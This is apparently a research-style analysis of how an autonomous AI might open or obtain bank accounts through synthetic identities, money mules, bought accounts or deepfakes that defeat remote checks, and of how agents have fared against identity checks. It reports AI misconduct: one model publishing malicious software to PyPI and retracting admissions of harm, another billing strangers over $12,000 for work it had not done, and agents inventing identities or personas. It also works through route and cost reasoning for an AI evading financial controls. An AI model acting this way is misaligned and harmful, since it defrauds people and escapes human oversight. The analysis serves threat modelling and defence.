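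The effect on fraud is unclear because the agency had set no measure of it when GAO reported in 2024. Officials said that their main goal was to recover the cost of building the service. Some indirect evidence comes from Eckerle (2023), in *When Failing an eCBSV Verification Isn't Indicative of Risk*. Eckerle works for SentiLink, a company that sells its own fraud score. He reports that 7.7% of checks failed to match, and believes that 41% of those failures were fraud and 46% were honest people whose details nearly matched. Applied to the 76.8 million checks made in 2023, that gives:

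- Failed checks: 76.8 million × 0.077 ≈ 5.9 million
- Failures due to fraud: 5.9 million × 0.41 ≈ 2.4 million
- Honest near-matches: 5.9 million × 0.46 ≈ 2.7 million

On these figures, the service flagged roughly 800 fraudulent applications for every report firms filed on a synthetic identity in 2021. The comparison is loose, partly because one fraudster can apply many times and many of the applicants were real people hiding bad credit behind a false number. SentiLink also benefits if banks believe they need its score to interpret a "no". Still, a bank that refused everyone who failed the check would turn away slightly more honest applicants than fraudulent ones.

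The agency now plans to tell banks which of the three details didn't match, which should help them tell a typing error from an invented identity. Officials had told GAO that more detail could help fraudsters learn how the matching works, so the new user agreement forbids firms from passing the explanation on to the applicant.

### Real people, wrong hands

Stolen personal data is plentiful. *Data breaches, phishing, or malware?* (Li, Ranieri et al., 2017) identified, over one year, 1.9 billion usernames and passwords that criminals had traded after data breaches. Americans made 1,358,253 complaints of identity theft in 2025, according to government figures in Experian's *U.S. Fraud and Identity Theft Losses Topped $15.8 Billion In 2025*.

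Losses can be very large where checks are weak. Burris (2026, *Burris Written Testimony*) told Congress that about $79 billion in fraudulent payments from three pandemic relief programmes involved stolen or invalid Social Security numbers. Burris is an executive at a company that sells identity checks, and the total mixes real people's numbers with false ones. But the fraudsters must have received much of this money through accounts at banks or payment firms, so many of those accounts presumably passed an identity check.

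A thief can also take over an account that already exists. Account takeover was still more common than synthetic identity fraud in 2025, according to vendor data in Biometric Update. *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains that getting money out is harder than getting into the account. US rules protect customers whose passwords are stolen, and banks can usually reverse a transfer that the customer did not make. The thief therefore needs a money mule, who receives the transfer and sends the money on in an irreversible form. When the bank reverses the first transfer, the mule bears the loss.

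A taken-over account would be a poor place for an AI to keep earnings, because the real owner can read the statements, spend the balance and ask the bank to lock everyone else out. A mule's account is more useful because its owner has agreed to share it, or at least doesn't object.

*Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem* (Ahmad and Deodhar, 2026) reports that the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre, a government body, has circulated a list of more than two million suspected "first-layer" mule accounts to banks. These accounts receive money straight from victims, so the list omits accounts further along the chain. Some mules take a cut, many respond to a job advertisement or a message promising commission, and a few never learn what their account was used for. Most of this recruitment could take place online, so an AI could in principle do it.

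Some people sell an account instead of sharing it. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) reports more than 38,000 listings on open marketplaces but fewer than 100 on underground ones. Social media accounts differ from bank accounts, and many never involved an identity check. But the study shows that trade in other people's accounts can grow large when sellers see little risk in advertising.

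### After the account changes hands

An identity check at account opening cannot detect that the customer sells the account six months later. The bank's records still contain the original customer's name, documents and perhaps face. Unless the bank repeats the check, it has to notice the change from how the account is used.

Banks have become better at this. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, describe a system that their employer, the Singapore bank OCBC, uses to find mules. It replaced fixed rules with a machine-learning model that considers 280 features of each customer, including sudden changes in activity and links to people whom the bank has already reported. Analysts confirmed 89% of its alerts, compared with 61% under the old rules. Monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302, so the number of confirmed mules roughly doubled:

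- Old rules: 211 × 0.61 ≈ 129 a month
- New model: 302 × 0.89 ≈ 269 a month

This is a big improvement, but it does not show how many mules the bank still misses. The model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, and analysts can investigate only the 100 or so most suspicious. Most of the model's features describe transactions, and only 16 cover the devices, sessions or channels a customer uses, which might reveal that another person or software has taken control of the account.

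Ahmad and Deodhar tested a different approach on five years of Indian bank data. Their model assesses each account together with the addresses and payees it shares with others. For a fair test, they gave the model a mule account's records only up to the day before investigators flagged the account. The model found nine in ten mule accounts, and 83% of the accounts it flagged were mules.

That result depends on how common mules were in the data. They made up 2.6% of the accounts, far more than a bank would normally expect. In the earlier example of a bank with 10 million customers, of whom 1,000 use their accounts illicitly, the same model would give:

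- True alerts: 1,000 × 0.90 = 900
- False alerts: 9,999,000 × 0.005 ≈ 50,000
- Share of alerts that are true: 900 ÷ 50,900 ≈ 1.8%

A bank could raise that share by reviewing only the highest scores, as OCBC does. But among the first hundred alerts in the Indian test, simpler models did better than the new one. If analysts can review only about a hundred cases a week, a bank might catch more mules by hiring more analysts than by using a better model.

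The Indian data also gives some idea of how long mule accounts last. The median mule account had 1,196 transactions on record before the cut-off, compared with 1,987 for ordinary accounts. Banks had evidently not caught most of these mules in their first few days. But some of those transactions may date from before the holder became a mule, so the count may overstate how long criminals had used the account. One mule account that the study follows week by week showed unusual activity in most of the 24 weeks before its cut-off.

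These models were trained on accounts that handled victims' money. A mule passes money on quickly, but an AI with honest earnings might leave most of its money in the account. The models would probably miss such an account more often than an ordinary mule's, unless its use changed suddenly or someone connected with it was already under suspicion.

### Which route would suit an AI?

| | Invented person | Real person's account |
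|---|---|---|
| Set-up time | Months or years, if a credit history is needed | As long as it takes to find a helper or seller |
| Cost | Mostly time and failed applications | A price or a share of the money |
| Human help | None in principle | At least one person |
| Lifetime | Possibly years, if nobody loses money | Until the bank or the holder objects |

Software can speed up some of the work of inventing people. The identity verification company Socure says one fraud ring used AI to create 24,148 synthetic identities and make 35,894 applications in about 30 days, Biometric Update reports. Many of the applications began within 48 hours of an identity's creation. The number of applications is poor evidence of how many accounts the ring obtained. A two-year repayment history still takes two years to build, so a control that requires a long history would slow an AI about as much as a human.

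An AI might not need that credit history, since it wants somewhere to keep money and may not want to borrow. A bank that relied on matching applications to existing records might accept an applicant with a fairly new credit file. A bank that required a live video or a passport would be harder to satisfy, depending on how well it detects forged faces and documents.

If a bank freezes a borrowed account, the real holder can answer the bank's questions and perhaps get the account working again. Nobody can do that for an account in an invented person's name, though investigators may also find nobody to question.

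A patient AI with no human contacts might prefer to invent a person, while one that needed money within weeks would probably look for a human helper. An AI could also try both, because losing an invented identity would not necessarily expose a borrowed account elsewhere.

### Do cheap accounts mean a weak barrier?

Stolen identities may sell for very little because something else criminals need is scarce, so a low price doesn't show that identity checks are only a minor expense for them. *Phishing and Money Mules* argues that stolen bank passwords are cheap because there are too few mules to help thieves use them. A thief with 1,000 passwords and two mules has little reason to pay much for another password. On this view, the barrier is finding mules, and the price of a password is a poor measure of how hard that is.

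A price can also be low because buyers don't trust the goods. In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009), Herley and Florêncio asked why anyone would sell a valuable stolen credential for a small fraction of its value. They concluded that the underground markets they examined were "lemon markets", where buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones and so refuse to pay much for either. Cheats, known as rippers, took money from other criminals and gave them nothing useful. Criminals still defraud each other. Wixey's *The scammers who scam scammers on cybercrime forums* describes a group of twenty fake marketplaces set up for this purpose.

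An AI buying an account would be easy to cheat because it has no legal recourse. Even if the account worked, the bank would still regard the seller as its customer, and the seller could ask the bank to restore their access.

The asking price therefore leaves out most of the cost of a bought account. A better measure also counts accounts that never work and money lost when the bank closes one:

cost per month = (asking price ÷ share of accounts that work + balance lost at closure) ÷ months the account lasts

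Suppose an account can handle $3,000 a month without looking unusual, half the accounts for sale work, and the user loses $1,500 when the bank closes one.

| Asking price | Months before closure | Cost per month | Share of the $3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 12 | $158 | 5% |
| $1,000 | 12 | $292 | 10% |
| $200 | 3 | $633 | 21% |
| Nothing | 3 | $500 | 17% |

These numbers are invented, but they show why an account with a low purchase price can still be expensive to use. Multiplying the price by five raises the cost from 5% to 10% of the money, while closing the account after three months instead of twelve raises it to 21%. Even a free account costs 17% if it lasts only three months, which is more than most of the Dutch traffickers paid to smuggle cash.

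Because of the monthly limit, an AI would need ten such accounts to handle $30,000 a month. It would have to find ten sellers and replace each account whenever a bank closed it. If the accounts lasted three months and half of those for sale worked, the AI would have to buy about 80 a year to keep ten running. These would cost $16,000 at $200 each, and the AI would lose another $60,000 in closed accounts.

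## How well do remote identity checks withstand deepfakes?

The best commercial systems catch nearly every attempt to fool a phone camera with a printed photograph, a screen or a mask. Far less public evidence exists on attacks that replace the camera's feed with false video. Deepfakes, which are software-generated images, video or sound that imitate a real person, are most useful in these attacks. They matter most to an AI with no willing human helper, since a helper can pass the check with their own face.

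### What a remote check compares

A customer who applies by phone usually photographs an identity document and then takes a selfie. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) divides the check into three parts. Document validation looks for signs of forgery. Face recognition compares the selfie with the portrait on the document. Liveness detection tests whether the selfie came from a living person. An *active* liveness system has the customer blink or turn their head, while a *passive* one works from an ordinary selfie.

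Firms can add other checks. Some apps read the chip in a passport. A firm can also compare the applicant's details with outside records, such as a credit file, and examine the applicant's device, for instance to see whether it has already been used to open several accounts. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) investigates another device signal, the small movements that a phone's sensors record while someone takes a selfie.

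No single layer is enough, because a thief can hold a genuine passport and a living person can hold a forged one.

### In front of the camera and behind it

Technical standards distinguish two kinds of attack. In a *presentation attack*, someone shows the camera a false object, such as a photograph or a mask. In an *injection attack*, someone bypasses the camera and feeds false images directly to the identity check, as ID Tech's *New standard introduced for assessing biometric injection attacks* explains.

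A liveness system can recognise a photograph partly because paper and screens look different from skin. An injected video, which bypasses the camera, need not show those differences. In Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*, Kévin Carta, who directs the testing firm CLR Labs, says that the best liveness systems easily recognise a screen, which gives attackers a reason to go around the camera.

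The two classes also have separate tests. ISO/IEC 30107 has long been the standard for presentation attacks. The European specification for injection attacks, CEN/TS 18099, is much newer and excludes presentation attacks, according to SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026). Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* reports that ISO has started work on an international standard for injection attacks. A product can therefore pass every test for one class of attack without being tested against the other.

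Regulators have begun to ask for both. European requirements for trust service providers, such as firms that issue electronic signatures, now include independent testing of injection detection. NIST, the US standards agency, lists controls for injection attacks and forged media among the changes in the latest revision of its *Digital Identity Guidelines*, by Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues. The guidelines on identity proofing apply to government services, though banks can choose to follow them.

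### What independent tests found

The best evidence comes from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which tested commercial systems in 2025 on three ordinary smartphones. For each measure, it set a threshold for acceptable performance and a stricter goal. The table shows how many systems met the threshold for keeping out impostors or forgeries.

| Part of the check | Systems tested | Met the security threshold |
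|---|---|---|
| Face matching, against similar-looking impostors | 16 | 7 |
| Document validation | 7 | 2 |
| Active liveness | 6 | 3 |
| Passive liveness | 12 | 1 |

Face matching was the strongest part of the checks. The most accurate system made 26 false matches in nearly 8 million comparisons, or about one in 300,000, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. On the median system, impostors who were demographically similar to their target were 11 times more likely to match than random impostors, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. One vendor, Shufti, reported 50 false matches in 250,000 comparisons with similar impostors, which is still only one in 5,000.

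However, these impostors used their own unaltered faces. A fraudster who edits an image to resemble the portrait on a document is much more likely to pass than a stranger of the same age and sex, so the low error rates do not apply to deepfakes.

Document validation was the weakest part. A government forensic laboratory helped supply the forgeries, and five of the seven systems accepted too many of them. One system accepted 13.8% of the forgeries. Another accepted over 10% of the forgeries but fewer than 3% of the genuine documents, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*.

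The liveness results varied widely. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that the best passive system accepted 1.7% of attacks, rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users and took 2.3 seconds. One active system stopped every attack but rejected about 6% of genuine users. In an earlier round, DHS carried out more than 1,200 presentation attacks. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that the median system let through 2% of screens and printouts, and the worst 88%.

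Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack in that earlier round, but a test of this size does not rule out occasional failures. Even if one system had faced 1,200 attacks and stopped them all, its true failure rate could be as high as about 0.25%.

Perfect scores may also not cover the hardest attacks. Facephi, another vendor, describes three classes of presentation attack in the DHS tests. Class A uses printouts and still images on screens, class B uses paper masks and video playback, and class C uses specialised hardware and takes a lot of money. When the vendor Aware announced that no attack had beaten its system in 2025, it mentioned only classes A and B.

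All of these liveness results concern presentation attacks, so they give no error rate for injection attacks. Better image generation probably hasn't made them badly out of date, because making the face on a screen more realistic doesn't hide the screen. But they are a poor guide to how the same products would handle an injected video made in late 2026.

### The cost of being strict

A bank could stop more fakes by making its checks stricter, but it would also turn away more honest customers. Howard and colleagues measured this tradeoff in September 2024 with 634 volunteers and nine passive liveness systems, which the vendors had set to reject 1% of genuine users.

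In office lighting, with staff guiding the volunteers, seven of the nine systems kept wrongful rejections below 3% on every phone. When volunteers took their selfies without help, only four did. In low light only one did, and a system that had rejected almost nobody in the office rejected 66% of genuine users on one phone. In the earlier DHS tests, active systems failed 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those over 45.

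These errors add up because a customer has to pass every check. If document validation, face matching and liveness detection each accept 96% of honest applicants, and their errors are independent, only 88% get through all three (0.96³). DHS tested more than 3,000 combinations of systems, and only 5% verified at least 90% of legitimate users, according to Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans*.

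A bank that loses one honest applicant in eight has good reason to loosen its settings or offer another way to verify identity, which may be easier to pass. Keesing Technologies' *Beyond frictionless KYC* warns that some firms quietly fall back on weaker checks when an app cannot read a passport's chip. Keesing sells document checks, but the warning is plausible because reading the chip cannot stop an applicant who is allowed to skip that step.

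### Official counts of deepfake accounts

Official data on successful fakes is scarce. The most useful figure is in a footnote to *Finance and innovation for the future of the economy* (Panetta, 2025), a speech by the governor of the Bank of Italy. The footnote cites data from CERTFin, the cybersecurity body for Italy's financial sector. In 2024, fraudsters used AI to help open about 250 of 500,000 new accounts, or 0.05%. CERTFin had recorded no such cases in 2023.

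Panetta's category is "deepfakes or false identities", so some of the 250 may not have involved a generated face. The 0.05% is a share of all 500,000 customers, almost all of whom were presumably honest, so it doesn't measure how often the checks failed. That failure rate would be 50% if fraudsters made 500 attempts, but only 1% if they made 25,000.

A Dutch case shows how much one person can affect such a count. According to Keesing, Dutch police said in December 2025 that a suspect had used stolen documents and deepfakes to open 46 bank accounts, equivalent to 18% of Italy's total for a year. Dutch News' *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026) reports that all the accounts were at ABN AMRO and that the identity documents came from social media and from people who had answered an advertisement for a flat. The security firm Brightside AI says the selfies blended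 the man's features with each victim's photograph.

ABN AMRO discovered the fraud because one application combined a woman's identity document with a selfie of a man. It then investigated and found the others. The defendant told the court that he knew nothing about deepfakes and that somebody else had controlled his computer remotely. In June 2026 he was sentenced to two and a half years in prison, with six months suspended (van Dijke, 2026, *2,5 jaar cel voor deepfake-oplichter, maakte bijna 50 bankrekeningen aan*).

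If the man had not made that mistake, the bank might have recorded no deepfake accounts instead of 46. Detected cases are therefore a lower bound on the number of false accounts. The undercount is probably larger for accounts that cause no losses, because they prompt no complaints.

### Warnings and demonstrations

In November 2024 FinCEN warned banks that generative AI had "greatly reduced the resources required to produce high-quality synthetic content". It said criminals had shown prerecorded deepfake videos during live checks, according to American Banker's *$300 AI tool kits let criminals bypass bank security* (2026). The alert is good evidence that criminals use this method, but it doesn't establish how often they succeed.

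The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) examined 17 face-swapping products discussed or advertised between July 2024 and April 2025. Its summary says that some can already undermine remote checks, though only five of the 17 appeared able to swap faces in real time. However, the report relied on the makers' documentation and websites rather than direct testing, and sellers have a reason to exaggerate.

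The World Economic Forum also examined eight injection products and concluded that most seemed unable to defeat modern checks reliably. It expected the fakes to improve quickly over the following 12 to 15 months. Most of that period has now passed, so the products may now defeat checks more reliably than it found.

At a security conference in 2026, Eric Huber of TD Bank showed a video in which software defeated an exchange's liveness check in five minutes, though he told the audience not to panic. American Banker reports that criminals can buy everything they need for less than $300. The demonstration shows that at least one real check could be defeated without expensive equipment. But speakers choose attacks that work, so one success doesn't show how many other firms would have stopped the attack.

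### Why growth figures say little

Companies that sell identity checks often publish much more dramatic numbers. Signicat reports that deepfake fraud attempts rose by 2,137% in three years, according to FF News' *Fraud Attempts With Deepfakes Have Increased by 2137%*. The World Economic Forum cites iProov's finding that injection attacks rose by 783% in 2024 and Jumio's finding that they rose by 88% in 2025.

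These percentages measure attempts, which can rise while successes fall. Suppose a firm faces 100 false applications one year and 10% succeed, so criminals open ten accounts. The next year attempts rise by 783%, to 883, but the firm has improved its checks and only 1% succeed, so criminals open about nine accounts.

A vendor can also count only the attempts it notices, so its figures leave out the successful attacks it missed. If it improves its detector or signs up more customers, it will report more attacks even if criminals are no more active.

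These figures can lose their original source and date as they are repeated. Biometric Update's *New deepfake tool shows why face alone is no longer proof of identity* attributes the finding of a 783% jump to another company, CaraComp, and presents it as news in 2026. Two firms could have measured exactly the same increase, but it is more likely that an old figure was credited to the wrong company.

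### A hundred attempts

A check that stops 99% of attempts sounds strong, but software can apply many times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

If a system lets through 1.7% of attacks, as the best passive one in the DHS tests did, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has an 82% chance of succeeding at least once. With 500 attempts, the chance is over 99%.

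Real attempts are not independent, because a firm can learn from each failure. If it rejects an application, it can block the phone, the document and the face, and look for them in later applications. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *d* the chance that a failed attempt gets the actor blocked for good. To succeed on the tenth attempt, the actor must have avoided a block in the first nine. Over *n* attempts:

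chance of at least one success = *s* × (1 − *r*^*n*) ÷ (1 − *r*), where *r* = (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*)

With *s* at 1% and *n* at 100, the results are:

| Chance that a failure leads to a block | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 63% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% |

A firm that links one in ten failed attempts to all of the actor's later attempts therefore cuts the actor's chance of success from 63% to 9%, without improving its camera check. The values of *d* are invented, and *d* would be lower for an actor who can change phones and documents. The calculation also assumes that the firm blocks the right person.

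Much of this protection disappears if banks don't share what they learn. Suppose the actor makes up to ten attempts at each of ten banks, and each failure has a one-in-ten chance of getting it blocked. The chance of at least one success is 9% if a block at one bank applies at all ten, but 48% if it applies only at that bank. US banks seem to share little, so the higher figure may be more realistic for them.

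The outcomes of repeated attempts can also be linked, because the same fake tends to get the same result. Suppose 1% of fakes fool a particular check every time and the other 99% never do. The check stops 99% of attempts on average, but an actor who submits one fake 100 times has a 1% chance of succeeding every time and a 99% chance of never succeeding. A low average error rate therefore doesn't rule out a weakness that somebody can use repeatedly, as the man in the Dutch case apparently did.

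In the same case, a single mismatch led the bank to the other accounts, so linking can also expose accounts that are already open. An actor is therefore more likely to get at least one account than to keep it, and one who has opened many accounts in the same way may lose them all at once.

### Which layers has image generation weakened?

Image generation has probably done the most damage to checks on photographs of documents, but these checks were already weak. Dutch police found 915,655 fake identity documents after seizing one website that produced them, according to Help Net Security's *Seized VerifTools servers expose 915,655 fake IDs, 8 arrested*. The site had registered users as early as February 2021, before good image generators were widely available. The market for forged pictures was already large before AI made them cheaper and more varied.

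Face matching is as accurate as before at judging whether two images look alike, but a match is now weaker evidence that they show the same person, because software can alter a selfie to fit a document. The check therefore relies on liveness detection to establish that the selfie is real.

Liveness detection still works well against objects in front of the camera, at least in the better products, but it has weakened more against injected video. Asking someone to blink or turn their head was a good way to rule out a photograph or a recording, but deepfake software can now generate the movement on demand. The World Economic Forum found that the deepfake software it studied often responded to such requests late or out of step. These errors will probably shrink as the software gets faster.

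Firms can instead try to confirm that the video came from a real phone's camera. A more convincing fake face does not help an attacker pass this test, but tampering with software may. Capable AI could help attackers do that, or help security engineers prevent it.

Image generation has not weakened the checks that don't rely on images. A generated face cannot make a name match a Social Security number, create a two-year credit history or account for €90,000 arriving from strangers. But checks against records remain weak against stolen identities. Generated faces also make it harder to link applications by face, since each one can show a different person, though applications can still be linked through phones, addresses and payees.

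Selfie checks used to be an obstacle for an AI without a human helper, but a generated video might now pass them at a firm with weak injection detection. The AI would still need a document or stolen details that passed the other checks. The bank could also ask the customer to visit a branch at any time, which the AI could not do however good its video was.

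## What has happened when AI agents met identity checks?

AI agents have earned almost nothing when people have asked them to make money, but identity checks explain only part of this. An agent that stalls at a check may be unable to pass it, may decline to try, or may not need to pass it. The published trials include examples of all three. Some of these obstacles would be much more likely than others to stop a capable AI that was willing to lie.

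### Two accounts that seem to conflict

According to a fraud-prevention executive, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research ran a trial in spring 2026 in which it gave an agent $5,000 and four days. All four runs reportedly earned nothing and stalled at identity checks and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block automated visitors. The account is second-hand, and the executive's industry benefits if such checks look effective. Four runs is also a very small sample, because an agent that succeeded half the time would still fail all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). "Stalled" could mean that the agent failed a check or refused to attempt one.

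An AI agent called Tenner gave a very different account in an email to the security expert Bruce Schneier, who published it in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (2026). Tenner, which ran on Anthropic's Claude model, had a server, a crypto wallet holding $4.75, and 24 hours to raise the balance to $10. It wrote that identity verification had blocked it "zero times in twenty hours", because other obstacles always came first.

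| Obstacle | What happened | What would overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHAs | Several social networks and other sites stopped Tenner at sign-up | Skill at passing tests for bots |
| Internet address | GitHub refused connections from Tenner's data centre | A connection that the site trusts |
| Account age | A forum deleted a post because the account was under seven days old | Time |
| Settlement | Payment and freelance platforms would have paid out too late | Time |
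| Computing power | Tenner's server was too small to run the browser that Reddit's sign-up page needs | Money |

The settlement delay explains much of the "zero". Firms such as PayPal, Stripe and Upwork take about two days to pay out, so an agent with a 24-hour deadline had no reason to apply to them. These firms are also the most likely to ask who a customer is. With a week, Tenner could have waited for the money, and the identity check would have been the next obstacle.

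Tenner would then have had to stop, because it was under orders not to borrow its operator's identity, forge documents or defeat identity verification. It also had to admit to being an AI if anyone sincerely asked. The email is therefore poor evidence that identity checks are weak. It does suggest that an agent can fail long before it reaches one, but this relies on Tenner's own explanation, and AI models can be wrong about why they failed.

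The two accounts are compatible. Redwood's agent reportedly had four times as much time as Tenner and about a thousand times as much money, so it could have reached checks that Tenner never did.

More generally, the number of times a check blocks an agent depends on what comes before it. Suppose an agent applies to 100 services, each of which sets a CAPTCHA first and then an identity check that the agent can never pass:

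| Share of CAPTCHAs the agent solves | Stopped by the CAPTCHA | Stopped by the identity check |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 95% | 5 | 95 |

The identity check is equally strong in every row. If agents get better at CAPTCHAs, identity checks will stop more of them, even if nobody improves the checks.

Tenner did find one place that required no identification, a job market built for AI agents. It accepted a cryptographic key that Tenner had generated 30 seconds earlier. But the only task that would pay quickly enough required a stake of $13.27, almost three times what Tenner had, and the market held only about half the rewards it advertised.

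### CAPTCHAs test for bots

CAPTCHA stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart" (Capelouto, 2026, *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*). It tests whether a visitor is automated, not who the visitor is, so a fraudster with a stolen passport can pass while an honest agent working for a verified principal may fail. An identity check can stop the fraudster and accept the agent. Meow, for example, lets an agent fill in the application as long as the human owner proves who they are.

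Tenner complained that websites give an agent no benefit for being honest. It said it was an AI in the first line of everything it posted, and sites blocked it just as they would block a bot that hid this. An agent that wanted to get through would therefore have a reason to pretend to be human.

The most detailed record of an agent struggling with sign-up tests is in a report Anthropic published in September 2026. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had been told during a hacking exercise that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The model decided to publish malicious software on PyPI, a public index of Python software, and needed an account to do so.

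Mythos 5 settled on this plan by its 69th action out of 1,881 and published the software at around its 1,400th, about 70% of the session later. The CAPTCHA caused only part of the delay, because the model also needed an email address that PyPI would accept. It needed a phone number to get an email account, and it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one but failed to get any.

One puzzle asked Mythos 5 to pick out the shape that didn't match the others. The model went over the images so many times that the puzzle expired, according to the press report quoted in Schneier's *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (2026). The sign-up tests delayed Mythos 5, but it eventually registered. PyPI then removed the software within an hour, though 15 outside systems had already installed it. Checking an account's activity can be useful even after sign-up checks have failed.

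Schneier contrasts this with unofficial reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed all 48 levels of a game made up of CAPTCHA-style puzzles, and finds it hard to know what to believe. Both accounts could be true, since they concern different models and a game checks only the answers. A real CAPTCHA may also assess the visitor, so an agent could solve the puzzle and still look suspicious. Google's version collects people's browsing history, among other things, according to the United Nations University.

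UNU considers CAPTCHAs increasingly ineffective against bots, and they still put off customers. In one case, the share of people who completed a sign-up form rose from 48% to 64% after invisible spam detection replaced the CAPTCHA. Businesses therefore have a commercial reason to drop CAPTCHAs, regardless of how AI develops.

Some websites use a simpler test. In a second email to Schneier, an AI agent described a survey of Lemmy, a network of independently run discussion forums. Of the 257 forums that required an application, eight had put an instruction for bots in the form. On the largest of the eight, a human would ignore the instruction, but a careless AI would follow it and give itself away. The test takes almost no effort to set up, but it only catches naive models.

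Agents have also improved quickly at simplified versions of identity checks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) includes such checks in a set of 20 tests of whether a model could copy itself. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records that the best success rate on 11 of these tests rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025. However, an agent that passes a simplified test might still fail the checks at a real bank.

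### Agents that already had an account

Other trials removed the identity check in advance. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes giving an OpenAI model a Meow bank account with $250 in it, a payment card with another $100, an email address and a working iPhone app. The company told the agent to grow the business as much as possible. After 24 hours, the app had gone from 61 users to 66, and the agent had $250.50 left and had brought in no new revenue. The agent had spent much of the day looking for a way to reach customers.

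The company then repeated the experiment with seven models, giving each one $300, its own computer and 72 hours. These models also earned nothing, according to Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). Almost every agent put itself to sleep for most of its time, and one slept for more than 40 hours straight.

One of the seven, Qwen 3.8, sent so many emails that its email providers blocked it. It then used the payment firm Stripe to bill strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices. If anyone had paid, the identity check would not have prevented the fraud, but the money would presumably have gone to an account that a human had verified, so the victims would have had somebody to pursue.

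These agents failed to earn money even with a human's account, so an identity check did not cause their failure. The trials were short, though, and few human businesses find paying customers in three days.

The seven agents used about $2,800 of computing in 72 hours, or roughly $133 a day each. At that rate, an independent AI would need about $4,000 a month just to cover its own computing. That is more than the €3,000 a month that could pass through the small translation company's account without looking unusual. Cheaper models would reduce the cost, but an AI that worked all day without pausing would spend more.

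### Agents that refused

Some agents have turned down a chance to get past a check. In a simulation described in *Asking agents to make money to survive*, an agent with a budget of 10,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) failed to earn anything honestly and was about to run out. It wrote, "I'd rather die honest at 418 tokens than rich by breaking verification systems".

Another agent in the same simulation had a larger budget, a million tokens, and behaved differently. When a job platform asked for its real identity, it invented a name, date of birth, address and phone number. It also made up an answer to a CAPTCHA, but the simulator rejected the answer. The larger budget may not have caused the difference, because two runs of the same agent can differ.

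Anthropic replayed parts of the PyPI session and interrupted Mythos 5 to ask why it was continuing when it thought there was a 5% chance that its target was real. The model lowered its estimate to 1 or 2% and said it would stop if it met identity verification that looked genuine.

There are good reasons to doubt that promise. When the model had admitted that its actions might do real harm, Anthropic asked why it was carrying on. It withdrew the admission in 56% of these cases and stopped or did less in only 7%. Reminders of the rules also wore off quickly. The model stopped 90% of the time when a reminder to stay within the task came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

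Once the model was told plainly that it was dealing with a live system on the public internet, it never uploaded the software by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. Its refusals therefore depended on whether it believed the harm was real. A model that had convinced itself it was in a simulation might treat a real bank's identity check as part of the exercise.

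Other cases suggest that agents don't refuse reliably. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Claude submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which an agent invented online personas to win approval for malicious code, but a human reviewer rejected the code.

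Losing money may further weaken an AI agent's refusals. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy of small businesses run by AI agents, and many of the businesses went bankrupt. They found that pressure to recover losses could change which tools an agent chose, and that the available ways to recover them were often harmful. An AI trying to survive on its own earnings would face similar pressure.

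### Payments that need no identity

An agent that pays from a self-hosted wallet does not have to pass an identity check. Several companies have built payment systems for agents. The most widely used is x402, a protocol that lets software pay as part of an ordinary web request. The seller's server replies with a price, and the buyer's software sends back a signed authorisation to pay. An intermediary then checks the authorisation and records the payment on a blockchain.

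Most of the money that moves through x402 does not appear to come from AI agents. If agents already did a lot of business this way, identity checks would matter less to them. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain investigation company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) started with every payment that known intermediaries had settled on three blockchains since May 2025. He removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two buyers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, then applied two tests to what was left.

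| Payments | Amount | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| All settled payments | $52.7 million | 100% |
| Left after screening | $25.6 million | 49% |
| Could plausibly come from agents | $1.9 million | 3.6% |
| Meet the stricter test | $0.15 million | 0.3% |

The looser test counted buyers whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The stricter one also required them to do this for months, and either to appear in a public register of agents or to buy from more than one seller. Hodge assumes that a real agent shops around, while a simple script repeatedly pays the same price. He acknowledges that this may miss agents that do only one job.

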